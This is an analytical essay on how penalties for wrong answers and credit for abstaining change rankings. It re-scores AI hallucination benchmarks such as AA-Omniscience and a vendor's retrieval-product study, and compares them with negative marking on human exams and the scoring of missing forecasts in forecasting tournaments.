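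The prompts never stated the threshold, so a model had to derive it from the points. Kalai and colleagues stated it in their notes, which may partly explain why their models responded more, although the models and questions also differed.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and then applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence themselves. This improved every model's result on Humanity's Last Exam and changed the order. The scores below are averages over penalties of 10 and above, each divided by 1 + L:

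| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

These four models were the best of the ten when they decided for themselves whether to answer, but their order reverses completely when a threshold on their stated confidence is used instead. GPT-5-nano comes first in the last column largely because it stated low confidence, 51% on average, so the threshold withheld most of its answers. Its score is close to zero, which any system could get by declining every question. A test's designer has to choose whether to score the model's own decision or one based on its stated confidence, and here that choice determines the winner. The test used only 128 questions at each penalty, so small gaps in the table mean little.

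An outside threshold isn't neutral either, because the author also has to choose which questions to use to adjust the models' confidence. Moon tried such a threshold after making this adjustment with questions whose answers were known. When those questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than the single line about abstaining.

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports similar insensitivity. It told 11 models about penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and as the penalty rose, they scored worse than if they had always abstained. The paper concludes that prompts can't override what training has taught, and proposes training with the penalty instead. The first claim is too strong, because one line raised abstention to 91% in Moon's experiment.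 A better reading is that prompts can change how often a model abstains without making it respond to the number they contain.

Rewarding abstention seems to work better than penalizing errors. *I-CALM* starts from the mixed scheme described earlier, in which answering is worth 2p − 1 points on average and so beats the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 0.7. The authors then changed one number at a time for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, and forced a guess after each abstention to see which errors the model had avoided:

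| Points for correct, wrong, abstain | Answering pays above | Errors avoided by abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never | 78% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made the model abstain unless it was almost certain, but it avoided no more errors than before. Multiplying the abstention reward by 100 made it abstain much more often, though it should have abstained every time, because no answer could then earn as much as abstaining. Authors may therefore get different replies by rewarding abstention than by penalizing errors, even when the two schemes are mathematically equivalent.

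The same paper includes a plainer comparison, in which the authors either asked for an answer with no further instructions or told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain:

| Model | Accuracy when answering, plain question | Accuracy when answering, "I don't know" allowed | Coverage, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 78% | 29% |
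| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 88% | 0.2% |

The instruction exactly reverses the models' ranking by accuracy on the questions they answer. Llama's first place is meaningless in practice, because it answered only about one question in 500 and its lead over GPT-5 mini could be chance. But GPT-5 mini's lead over Gemini is well outside the margin of error. An author who reported only this measure could present either order as a fair comparison, because all three models had the same prompt.

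An explicit instruction to abstain can matter more than the size of the stated penalty. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They then measured how often a model still chose one of the remaining options, counting only questions it had reliably solved before the deletion. Gemini-3.0-Flash's rate of invalid choices stayed between 9.1% and 10.2% whether the stated penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. The rate was 31.2% when the prompt only described the scoring, and 9.1% when it also included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid.

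The penalty's weak effect is less informative here than in the other studies. A correct answer would have earned 4 points, so the three penalties imply thresholds of only about 11%, 20% and 33%, and a model that has noticed that every option is wrong should abstain at all of them. The instruction had a clearer effect, which varied between models. With the scoring alone, Gemini-3.0-Flash made invalid choices more often than GPT-5-mini (31.2% against 23.5%), but with the fuller instruction it made them less often (9.1% against 12.8%). Since each model's rate covers only the questions it had solved, Kim and Jung warn against using the rates to rank the models directly.

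### Whether any author exploited the wording

These papers all varied the prompt wording on purpose and reported the results for each version. They show that an author could determine the winner by choosing the prompt, but they give no evidence that anyone has done so.

Kalai and colleagues declare in their article that three of the four work or have worked for OpenAI, so theirs is the study where a reader might look for a motive. Its results don't suggest tuning in favour of GPT-5. At L = 1, GPT-5 is third on both rubrics, and the open rubric helps xAI's Grok most. At L = 3, GPT-5 comes last on the open rubric. The comparison of the two smaller models does favour the newer one, but OpenAI makes both. A company whose newer models abstain more has an interest in tests that don't penalise abstention, and so does any competitor with equally cautious models.

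Moon's record of the work shows that such a choice can arise as early as the pilot. In a pilot on 80 questions, the line about "I abstain" raised abstention in three models. Moon then made the wording without that line the main format and logged the decision. Another author could have seen the same results, chosen the wording with the line, and published a test on which small open models looked extremely cautious, without mentioning the pilot or the other wording. The published prompt and scores would have been accurate, but readers could not have known that the author had already seen the line's effect.

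## Public benchmarks and competitions re-scored

Anyone can re-score a published test if its author gives enough figures to work out how many replies were right and wrong. Re-scoring shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule, but not why the author chose that rule. This section covers a public leaderboard, a company's comparison of its own product with two rivals, and a pair of contests run by Meta.

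### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and programming. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, and a Google model labels each reply correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the net score, so L = 1, and a partly correct reply earns zero, the same as an abstention.

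The models' prompt specifies that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much. Any penalty above zero fits that wording, so the test is halfway between an open rubric and a closed one.

Jackson and colleagues point out that only three of the 36 models scored above zero under their rule, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one.

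Their published figures are enough to try this. Besides accuracy and the net score, they report a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct. Multiplying that rate by the share of questions a model failed to get right gives its wrong answers as a share of the whole test. For four of the launch models, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 |
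|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 19.5 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 14.3 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 5.1 | −6 |

With a penalty of half a point per error (L = 0.5), all four models score higher than they would by always abstaining. Opus stays ahead of Grok, but by so little that rounding could reverse their order. The biggest change is between Haiku and GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues highlight Haiku as a cheap model that scores above GPT-5, but the two are tied at L = 0.83, and GPT-5 leads by nine points at L = 0.5. Someone who chose Haiku because of the published ranking would have accepted, probably without noticing, that an error does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good.

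Readers can also miss that a model scores zero on this scale if it declines every question. In a December 2026 article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a small Chinese model, Artificial Analysis described knowledge as a "relative strength", although the model had a net score of −2. That is fair as a comparison, since two rivals scored −6 and −11, but all three would have scored higher by declining every question. At L = 0.5, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B would score above zero if it got more than 2% of the questions right.

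### What the hallucination rate divides by

At its release in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported both figures and explained that the model was more likely than its rivals to attempt questions it couldn't answer correctly. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the 86% figure under a heading that described hallucinations as the model's weak spot.

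GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions wrongly. The 86% figure is those errors divided by the 43% of questions it didn't get right, though a reader could easily take it to mean that most of the model's answers were false.

The same month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave net scores of 33 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 to Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 to GPT-5.5. Combined with the hallucination rates, these give the counts for all three. The fourth column treats partly correct replies as abstentions:

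| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong as a share of answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 36% |

GPT-5.5's error rate is 1.3 times Opus's as a share of answers given, 1.9 times as a share of all questions, and 2.4 times as a share of replies that weren't correct. Gemini and Opus look about equally reliable by the share of their answers that are wrong, but Opus looks far better by hallucination rate.

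The company's choice of denominator is meant to isolate what a model does when it lacks the answer, which users who ask obscure questions have reason to care about. But the rate also depends on how much the model knows. If GPT-5.5 forgot the answers to ten of every hundred questions and declined those questions instead, its hallucination rate would fall from 86% to 70%, even though it would make just as many errors and score lower at every penalty. A model can therefore score higher than another at every penalty and still have the higher hallucination rate.

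A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost every question, and declining all of them would give 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A rate of 1% means that the model gave wrong answers to at most about 1% of all questions. Judging by its name, MiniCPM5-1B has about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know many answers to questions meant for experts, so it almost certainly declined nearly all of them.

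### Version 1.1

In October 2026 the company replaced the question set. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half as many as before. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median change of 0.6. The company also released a new public sample, on which 86 models scored almost exactly as they did on the private questions (a correlation of 0.991).

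The penalty stayed at 1. Dropping easy questions that two models both answered correctly lowers their net scores but doesn't change how they compare. Each loses the same number of correct answers and no errors, so the penalty at which their scores cross stays the same. Their hallucination rates don't change either, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page had a different leader on each measure:

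- **Accuracy:** Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68%.
- **Net score:** Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54.
- **Hallucination rate:** Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 4%.

Fable's net score was 46, so it got 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so if C is its correct share, its wrong share is 0.11 × (1 − C). The correct share minus the wrong share must equal 0.54, which gives about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong.

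| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 57.0 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 56.3 | 54 |

The two models' scores are equal at about L = 0.54, though rounding in the published figures means the true value could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues suggested a half-point penalty, which is close to that value. If the company had adopted it for version 1.1, the page would have shown a near tie, with Fable perhaps a fraction ahead. Carbon's published lead, at L = 1, is about four standard errors if the models' answers are independent, so a different draw of 3,000 questions would almost certainly not reverse the order.

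Argon ranks first only under a much harsher rule. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, Fable's score. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is therefore at most about 48%, and it would overtake Carbon only at a penalty of about 4 or more.

The company's broader Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests, doesn't use the net score. It gives AA-Omniscience 15 points out of 100: ten for accuracy and five for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that declines every question gets all five of the latter. The index also inherits the flaw in the hallucination rate. On the rounded figures, Fable earns 8.36 of the 15 points. If it had correctly answered one more question in a hundred instead of declining it, it would have earned 8.35, because the gain in accuracy adds a tenth of a point and the rise in the hallucination rate subtracts slightly more.

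Carbon gets 10.3 points, even though weighting accuracy twice as heavily as hallucination seems to favour a knowledgeable model like Fable. The two models' hallucination rates (69% against 11%) differ far more than their accuracy does, so hallucination decides the order despite its smaller weight.

### The figure a laboratory would choose

Artificial Analysis doesn't make any of the models it ranks, and it publishes all three measures. A laboratory that announces a new model has more to gain from the choice, since it can quote whichever measure suits it. The leaders over the past year show how much room there is. The November 2025 row follows Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test:

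| Date | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | xAI (Grok 4) | Anthropic (Claude 4.1 Opus) | Anthropic (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenBMB (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Google (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Every laboratory in the table has led on at least one respectable measure, but none has led on the same measure throughout. If they had wanted only to finish first, Anthropic would have quoted the net score or the hallucination rate in 2025 and accuracy in 2026, and OpenAI would have quoted accuracy for GPT-5.5 in April and the net score for GPT-6 Astra in September.

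Google's launch of Gemini 3 cited SimpleQA accuracy, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and testing report for that model, gave a net score. A fair test for both is whether another standard measure would have changed the company's ranking. For Google it probably wouldn't have, because Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at every penalty on the closed-rubric counts from Kalai and colleagues.

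The choice of measure affects Anthropic's ranking more. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, ranked last of those four models on accuracy but second on net score. Anthropic could still reasonably argue that net score is the better measure of a model people rely on for facts.

OpenAI does well on the same test. Its 2025 article on hallucination ranked the newer of two OpenAI models higher despite that model's lower accuracy on SimpleQA, and the ranking holds at almost any penalty for wrong answers. The article also printed the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so readers could check the ranking. These documents are too few to show that any laboratory habitually picks the flattering figure. Stronger evidence would be a company dropping a measure in the same year that it lost the lead on it.

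### A vendor's test of three products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* is a harder case, because its three authors are from CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they tested. Each product searches a customer's documents and answers from them. The authors gave CustomGPT.ai's product and its rivals from OpenAI and Google the same 1,000 documents, one for each question in SimpleQA Verified, and asked every question three times. They also tested a model with no documents, and they used a penalty score with L = 4.

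| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 0.767 |
| No documents | 28.6% | 55.5% | 16.0% | −1.933 |

The authors recalculated the scores at penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty, and the authors concluded that their findings didn't depend on their choice of 4.

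However, the published scores also apply a second rule. While checking the documents, the authors found that 18 of them didn't contain the answer to their question. They kept those questions as "canaries" to test whether a product would abstain when its documents lacked the answer. Any answer to a canary counted as wrong, even a correct one. At L = 4, a product that answered a canary correctly from its model's general knowledge therefore got −4 instead of 1.

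Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials and got 33 right. OpenAI's product answered 12 and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9, with 6 right in each case. At L = 4 the fine takes 0.055 off Gemini's score and 0.010 off each of the others. The paper prints these counts, so removing the fine is simple arithmetic:

| Penalty L | OpenAI, published | OpenAI, no fine | Gemini, published | Gemini, no fine | CustomGPT.ai, published | CustomGPT.ai, no fine |
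|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

Without the fine, Gemini leads at L = 1. Its lead over OpenAI is only 0.009, which could easily be chance, but the claim that OpenAI's product is ahead at every tested penalty no longer holds. The penalty at which the two tie rises from about 0.55, below the lowest penalty tested, to about 1.8.

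The effect on the vendor's own product is larger. With the fine, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at a penalty of about 5.6 and ranks second at L = 9. Without it, CustomGPT.ai doesn't overtake Gemini until the penalty reaches about 13, and it ranks last of the three products at every penalty in the table. Eighteen questions out of a thousand can change the ranking this much because each fined answer loses 1 + L points, so the fine grows with the penalty. The authors varied L but kept the fine in every row, so their check couldn't have revealed how much the ranking depended on the fine.

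A company that buys such a product usually wants answers it can trace to its own documents. A model that fills gaps from memory may answer correctly about a famous person but invent a clause in a contract. The paper makes this argument, but calls it a hypothesis and notes that its test doesn't cover private documents. A buyer who accepts the argument should care a great deal about canaries, but it doesn't follow that a correct answer from memory should lose as many points as a false one. The paper already reports how often each product answered canaries in a separate column, so the main score doesn't need to include that information.

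To their credit, the authors declare their conflict of interest and have released the prompts, replies, graders' votes and code. They also report that late votes from one grader, handled under a repair policy they had fixed in advance, changed 12 verdicts, 10 of them in favour of their own product. Those 10 verdicts are worth about 0.017 at L = 4, too little to change the order.

They also report that OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but that their own product, CustomGPT.ai, did not, because of an oversight. They call this conservative, meaning it worked against them. That is plausible for the canaries but less clear for the main score. CustomGPT.ai's answers were right 97.5% of the time, well above the 80% needed for answering to raise the expected score, and in pilot runs a third of its failures came when the answer was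 in the text it had retrieved. An instruction to decline more often might therefore have lowered its score.

The authors' product, from CustomGPT.ai, finished last of the three on the headline score, and they cite this as a reason to trust them. This reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's product had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so no penalty could have put CustomGPT.ai's first. To win, CustomGPT.ai would have needed a different measure. It has the best figure only on the canary rate, 16.7% against OpenAI's 22.2%, and the authors say that this gap, three questions against four, is too small to mean anything.

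The authors froze the configuration before the main run, but that doesn't rule out tuning either. They already knew roughly how the products behaved from pilots, including a set of 107 questions that contained all 18 canaries. They also used the pilots to repair a faulty classifier that would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer. The repair was plainly correct, and it helped their own product, which abstained most.

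### The CRAG contests

The entrants in Meta's contests did not write the rule used to score them. Meta ran the contests as part of the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, and entrants built systems that look up information before they answer. *CRAG* (2024), which describes the benchmark for the 2024 contest, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. The average is called "truthfulness". The 2025 contest, CRAG-MM, added questions about pictures, some of them taken with Meta's smart glasses. According to *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by one of the entrants, answers to questions asked one at a time could score only 1, 0 or −1, and truthfulness decided the final ranking.

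*Suggestion*, a post on the forum of the contest platform AIcrowd, complains that the automatic grading was so strict that everyone kept answering "I don't know" just to stay above zero. The participant thought human graders would have given credit for partly correct answers, and that systems that scored below zero might have done better with them but never reached human grading. The post doesn't name the contest, but the scoring and the two rounds of grading fit Meta's.

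One entrant's results bear out the first half of the complaint. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) gives figures for several versions of a system. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 104 questions:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 26 | 62 | 16 | −34.6% |
| Plain model with simple document search | 29 | 65 | 10 | −34.6% |
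| Full system | 15 | 3 | 86 | 11.5% |
| Full system with one component removed | 5 | 0 | 99 | 4.8% |

The full system declined 83% of the questions and got 11 fewer right than the plain model it was built on. It still scored far higher because it cut wrong answers from 62 to 3. Even the version that answered only five questions beat the plain model by 39 points.

Document search led the model to answer six more questions, three correctly and three incorrectly. Accuracy rose by three points, but truthfulness didn't change, because answers that are right half the time add nothing to that score when L = 1.

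Re-scoring suggests that this system's result did not depend on a finely chosen penalty. The plain model would beat the full one only at a penalty below about 0.19. The version with five answers would win at any penalty above about 3.3, though that figure is based on three wrong answers and could be badly off.

The winning teams also tried to avoid false answers. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), by the team that won the grand prize for questions about what the wearer of the glasses sees, describes training models in several stages to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Another team built detectors that look for signs of a false answer in a model's internal activity, as the title of *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) indicates. *CRAG-MM* (2025), the benchmark's own paper, reports that the winning solutions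 had the lowest hallucination rates mainly because they abstained more appropriately, which also led to lower accuracy and more missing answers.

The participant was right that successful entrants abstained a lot, but these papers don't support "everyone". "Just to ensure a score above zero" also understates what the best teams did, because any score above zero takes more right answers than wrong ones. *CRAG-MM* also compared the winner with three commercial systems and rated them above it, even though they had higher hallucination rates. Heavy abstention was a good way for a modest model to climb the ranking, but a system that knew more could answer more questions and still do well.

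The complaint about partly correct answers is stronger. Suppose a system estimates that its answer has a 30% chance of being perfect, a 30% chance of being acceptable and a 40% chance of being wrong. With half credit for acceptable answers, as in the four-step rule, answering is worth 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.40, or 0.05 points, so the system should answer. If a strict grader counts acceptable answers as wrong, answering is worth 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40 points, and the system should abstain. Strict grading therefore has the same effect as a higher penalty for wrong answers, even though the penalty hasn't changed. The participant wanted the grading prompt made public because entrants who can't see it have to guess how strict the grader is.

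Re-scoring is less informative here than in the CustomGPT.ai study, where the products answered without being given the scoring rule. The CRAG entrants knew the rule for months and trained their systems on it. If the penalty had been 0.2, the team that declined 86 questions would have had good reason to build a system that answered more of them.

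## Human exams and forecasting tournaments

Examiners had to decide how to score a blank answer long before anyone tested a language model. On a multiple-choice paper, a student who knows nothing can still pick up marks by luck. The classic remedy is the correction for guessing. On a question with k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points and a blank loses nothing. A blind guess is right one time in k, so on average it earns:

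1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

This is a penalty score with L = 1/(k − 1), and its answer threshold is 1/k. With five options, L is 0.25 and the threshold is 20%. With four, L is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%.

The 20% comes from the number of options, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer does. It is also so low that a student who wants the highest expected mark never needs to leave a blank. On average, a blind guess breaks even, and a student who can rule out one option gains 0.06 points by guessing among the other four.

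Many students leave blanks even when guessing would raise their expected score. Take a paper of 100 five-option questions that deducts a quarter point for each wrong answer, and two students who each know 60 answers and can rule out two options on the other 40. The student who guesses gets about 13 of those 40 right and 27 wrong, and finishes on 66.7 points on average. The student who leaves them blank finishes on 60, despite knowing just as much. Without a penalty, both would presumably answer everything and average 73.3.

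Examiners accept this because guessing adds noise to the marks. But the penalty reduces the noise only if it stops people from guessing. The total mark from forty blind guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points without a penalty and about 3.2 points with the quarter-point penalty, because wrong guesses then change the mark too.

### Who leaves questions blank

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested whether a penalty for wrong answers affects men and women differently. In the experiment, 406 people in the Boston area answered practice questions from SAT II history tests, and Baldiga varied whether a wrong answer lost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in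 attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

That laboratory test had low stakes. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) studied a high-stakes case, Chile's removal of the penalty from its national university entrance exam. The change shrank a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gender gaps in scores, but mainly among high performers and in maths, social science and chemistry. One plausible reason is that strong students had been skipping questions they had a good chance of getting right.

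The whole country changed its rule at once, so no group kept the penalty for comparison, and anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The penalty also explained only part of the gap. *Gender Gap in University Admission Test in Chile* found that gaps persisted between 2014 and 2018, and most of that period came after the reform. The SAT, the American college admissions test, dropped its quarter-point penalty in 2016 and went from five answer options to four.

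*Gender Differences in Academic Performance* describes a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 Spanish undergraduates, with penalties for errors on a randomly chosen part. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how many questions students answered, but not their overall scores. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that in Turkey's college admissions test, women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track, where men nevertheless skipped more in literature. So a penalty can disadvantage cautious people who know as much as others, as Baldiga's experiment shows, but how much it changes their marks depends on the exam.

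Rewarding blanks doesn't avoid the problem, since credit for a blank is mathematically equivalent to a penalty for errors on a different scale. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey Biel studied about 10,000 maths tests on which errors never lost points, but a blank earned a point on half of the questions. Women left more blanks than men when blanks earned points.

An examiner can change the effect of a fixed penalty by changing the number of answer options. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues studied a professional exam before and after a cut in the number of options. With fewer options, the existing penalty was exactly the one at which a blind guess breaks even. For example, with a penalty of 1/3, a blind guess loses marks on average when there are five options and breaks even when there are four.

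Examiners treat willingness to guess as a nuisance because it distorts their measure of knowledge. An abstention test for AI systems is meant to measure that willingness as well, so it needs a confidence threshold that suits the system's use. "Standard negative marking" rewards a system, on average, for answering five-option questions whenever it is more than 20% sure, which makes it a less neutral choice for such a test than its name suggests.

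### What a missing forecast is worth

Forecasting tournaments ask people, and now AI systems, for the probabilities of future events, and score them once the outcomes are known. Skipping a question is the abstention here. Organisers have several ways to treat it:

- Ignore the missing forecast and average over the questions answered.
- Fill in a forecast, either the crowd's or a default such as 50%.
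- Score every forecast relative to other people's, and count an absence as zero.
- Adjust each score for the difficulty of the question, then average over the questions answered.

Suppose Carla and Dev enter a ten-question tournament that uses the Brier score, where lower is better. On five easy questions, Carla, Dev and the crowd all forecast a 10% chance of events that don't happen. On the five hard questions, the crowd gives the actual outcome a 60% chance, Dev gives it 70%, and Carla doesn't answer.

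| Treatment of missing forecasts | Carla | Dev | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.010 | 0.050 | Carla |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast | 0.085 | 0.050 | Dev |
| Fill in 50% | 0.130 | 0.050 | Dev |
| Total lead over the crowd, zero for absence (higher is better) | 0 | 0.35 | Dev |
| Subtract the crowd's score as a measure of difficulty | 0 | −0.035 | Dev |

Dev matched Carla on every question she answered and beat the crowd on the rest, yet he loses to her if the organiser ignores the questions she skipped. If the organiser fills in forecasts for those questions instead, the choice of forecast can also decide who wins. If Dev had given only 55% to what happened on the hard questions, his average would be 0.106. Carla would beat him if the organiser filled in the crowd's forecast, but lose to him if the organiser filled in 50%.

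Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which hard questions a forecaster should skip if the organiser ignores unanswered questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If her forecast would be between 30% and 70%, answering will worsen her average whatever the outcome. A forecaster with a better record should skip more questions, as is also true when the measure is accuracy when answering.

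Scoring a forecaster against the crowd doesn't remove her incentive to skip questions if the organiser averages the differences. When the crowd says 5% and she knows the event won't happen, she can gain at most 0.0025, so answering would lower a good average. Adding up the differences removes that incentive but rewards copying. Suppose two rivals say 20% and 60%, and a third forecaster who knows nothing about the question enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.36 and theirs average 0.40. If it doesn't, hers is 0.16 and theirs average 0.20, so she beats the average rival by 0.04 either way.

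Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, tested whether forecasters' choice of questions is evidence of their skill. They extended a statistical model of forecasters' ability to include which questions each person chose. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and these choices provided information about ability beyond that in the forecasts alone. An organiser who ignores skipped questions therefore discards useful evidence. But the people studied were not scored in a way that rewarded answering more questions. If a leaderboard gave credit for doing so, bad forecasters could answer more too.

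### How Metaculus settled on its scores

Metaculus, a forecasting website, replaced its main scores in late 2023. Its peer score, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. The peer scores on any question add up to zero. Skipping a question also scores zero, so a forecaster gains, on average, by entering when they expect to do better than the typical rival.

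The older relative score compared each forecaster with the community's median forecast, which is much harder to beat. Metaculus explains that most people had negative relative scores, and that many found this demoralising and stayed out of tournaments. Changing the comparison therefore lowered the skill a forecaster needs to benefit from taking part.

Metaculus described how it chose the ranking rule for its accuracy medals. It first ranked people by average peer score, but those at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the top forecasters had answered between 30 and 40, and changing the minimum changed who ranked highest. The final rule brings anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero. Someone who averages +30 on ten questions gets 7.5, while someone who averages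 +10 on 60 questions keeps the 10.

Metaculus chose this ranking rule after looking at the winners, and that freedom makes readers suspicious of a scoring rule. It had a good reason to change the rule, because its first two rules rewarded luck and a narrow band of participation. It also disclosed what it had tried, so even readers who disagree with the number 40 know that the rule came after the results.

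Under the new rule, a forecaster who has already answered 40 questions still has a reason to skip any question on which she expects to score below her own average, because answering it would probably lower that average. Metaculus acknowledges this, and has considered letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, that the question shouldn't count.

In its tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus ranks bots by total peer score instead of the average. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 forecasting bots competed on 297 questions. Metaculus reports that winstonBot came 21st after answering 137 questions and futuresearch came 41st after answering 51, although both had averages good enough for the top five. Metaculus uses the total because the two bots may have been lucky on a small number of questions. A user choosing which bot to consult on a given question would care more about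 the average, with a suitable margin of error.

### ForecastBench changes its ruler

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares language models with human forecasters. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series such as share prices. It first ranked entrants by their plain Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this worked while everyone answered the same questions, but failed once new models were answering new ones.

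In 2025 they switched to a difficulty-adjusted score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests a forecasting system on the benchmark, gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

On market questions, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. On data questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how all the entrants did. Entrants then earn little credit for easy questions, so Carla's strategy stops working.

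The adjustment seems to be an improvement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, cites the institute's own simulations, which compared rankings from several scores with the true order of skill. The difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, against 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But a simulation has to assume how difficulty works, and the live comparison depends heavily on that assumption. The benchmark's human experts are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered their questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, the leading model in 2025, shared no questions with them, so the two can be compared only through other models, as Bastani and colleagues say.

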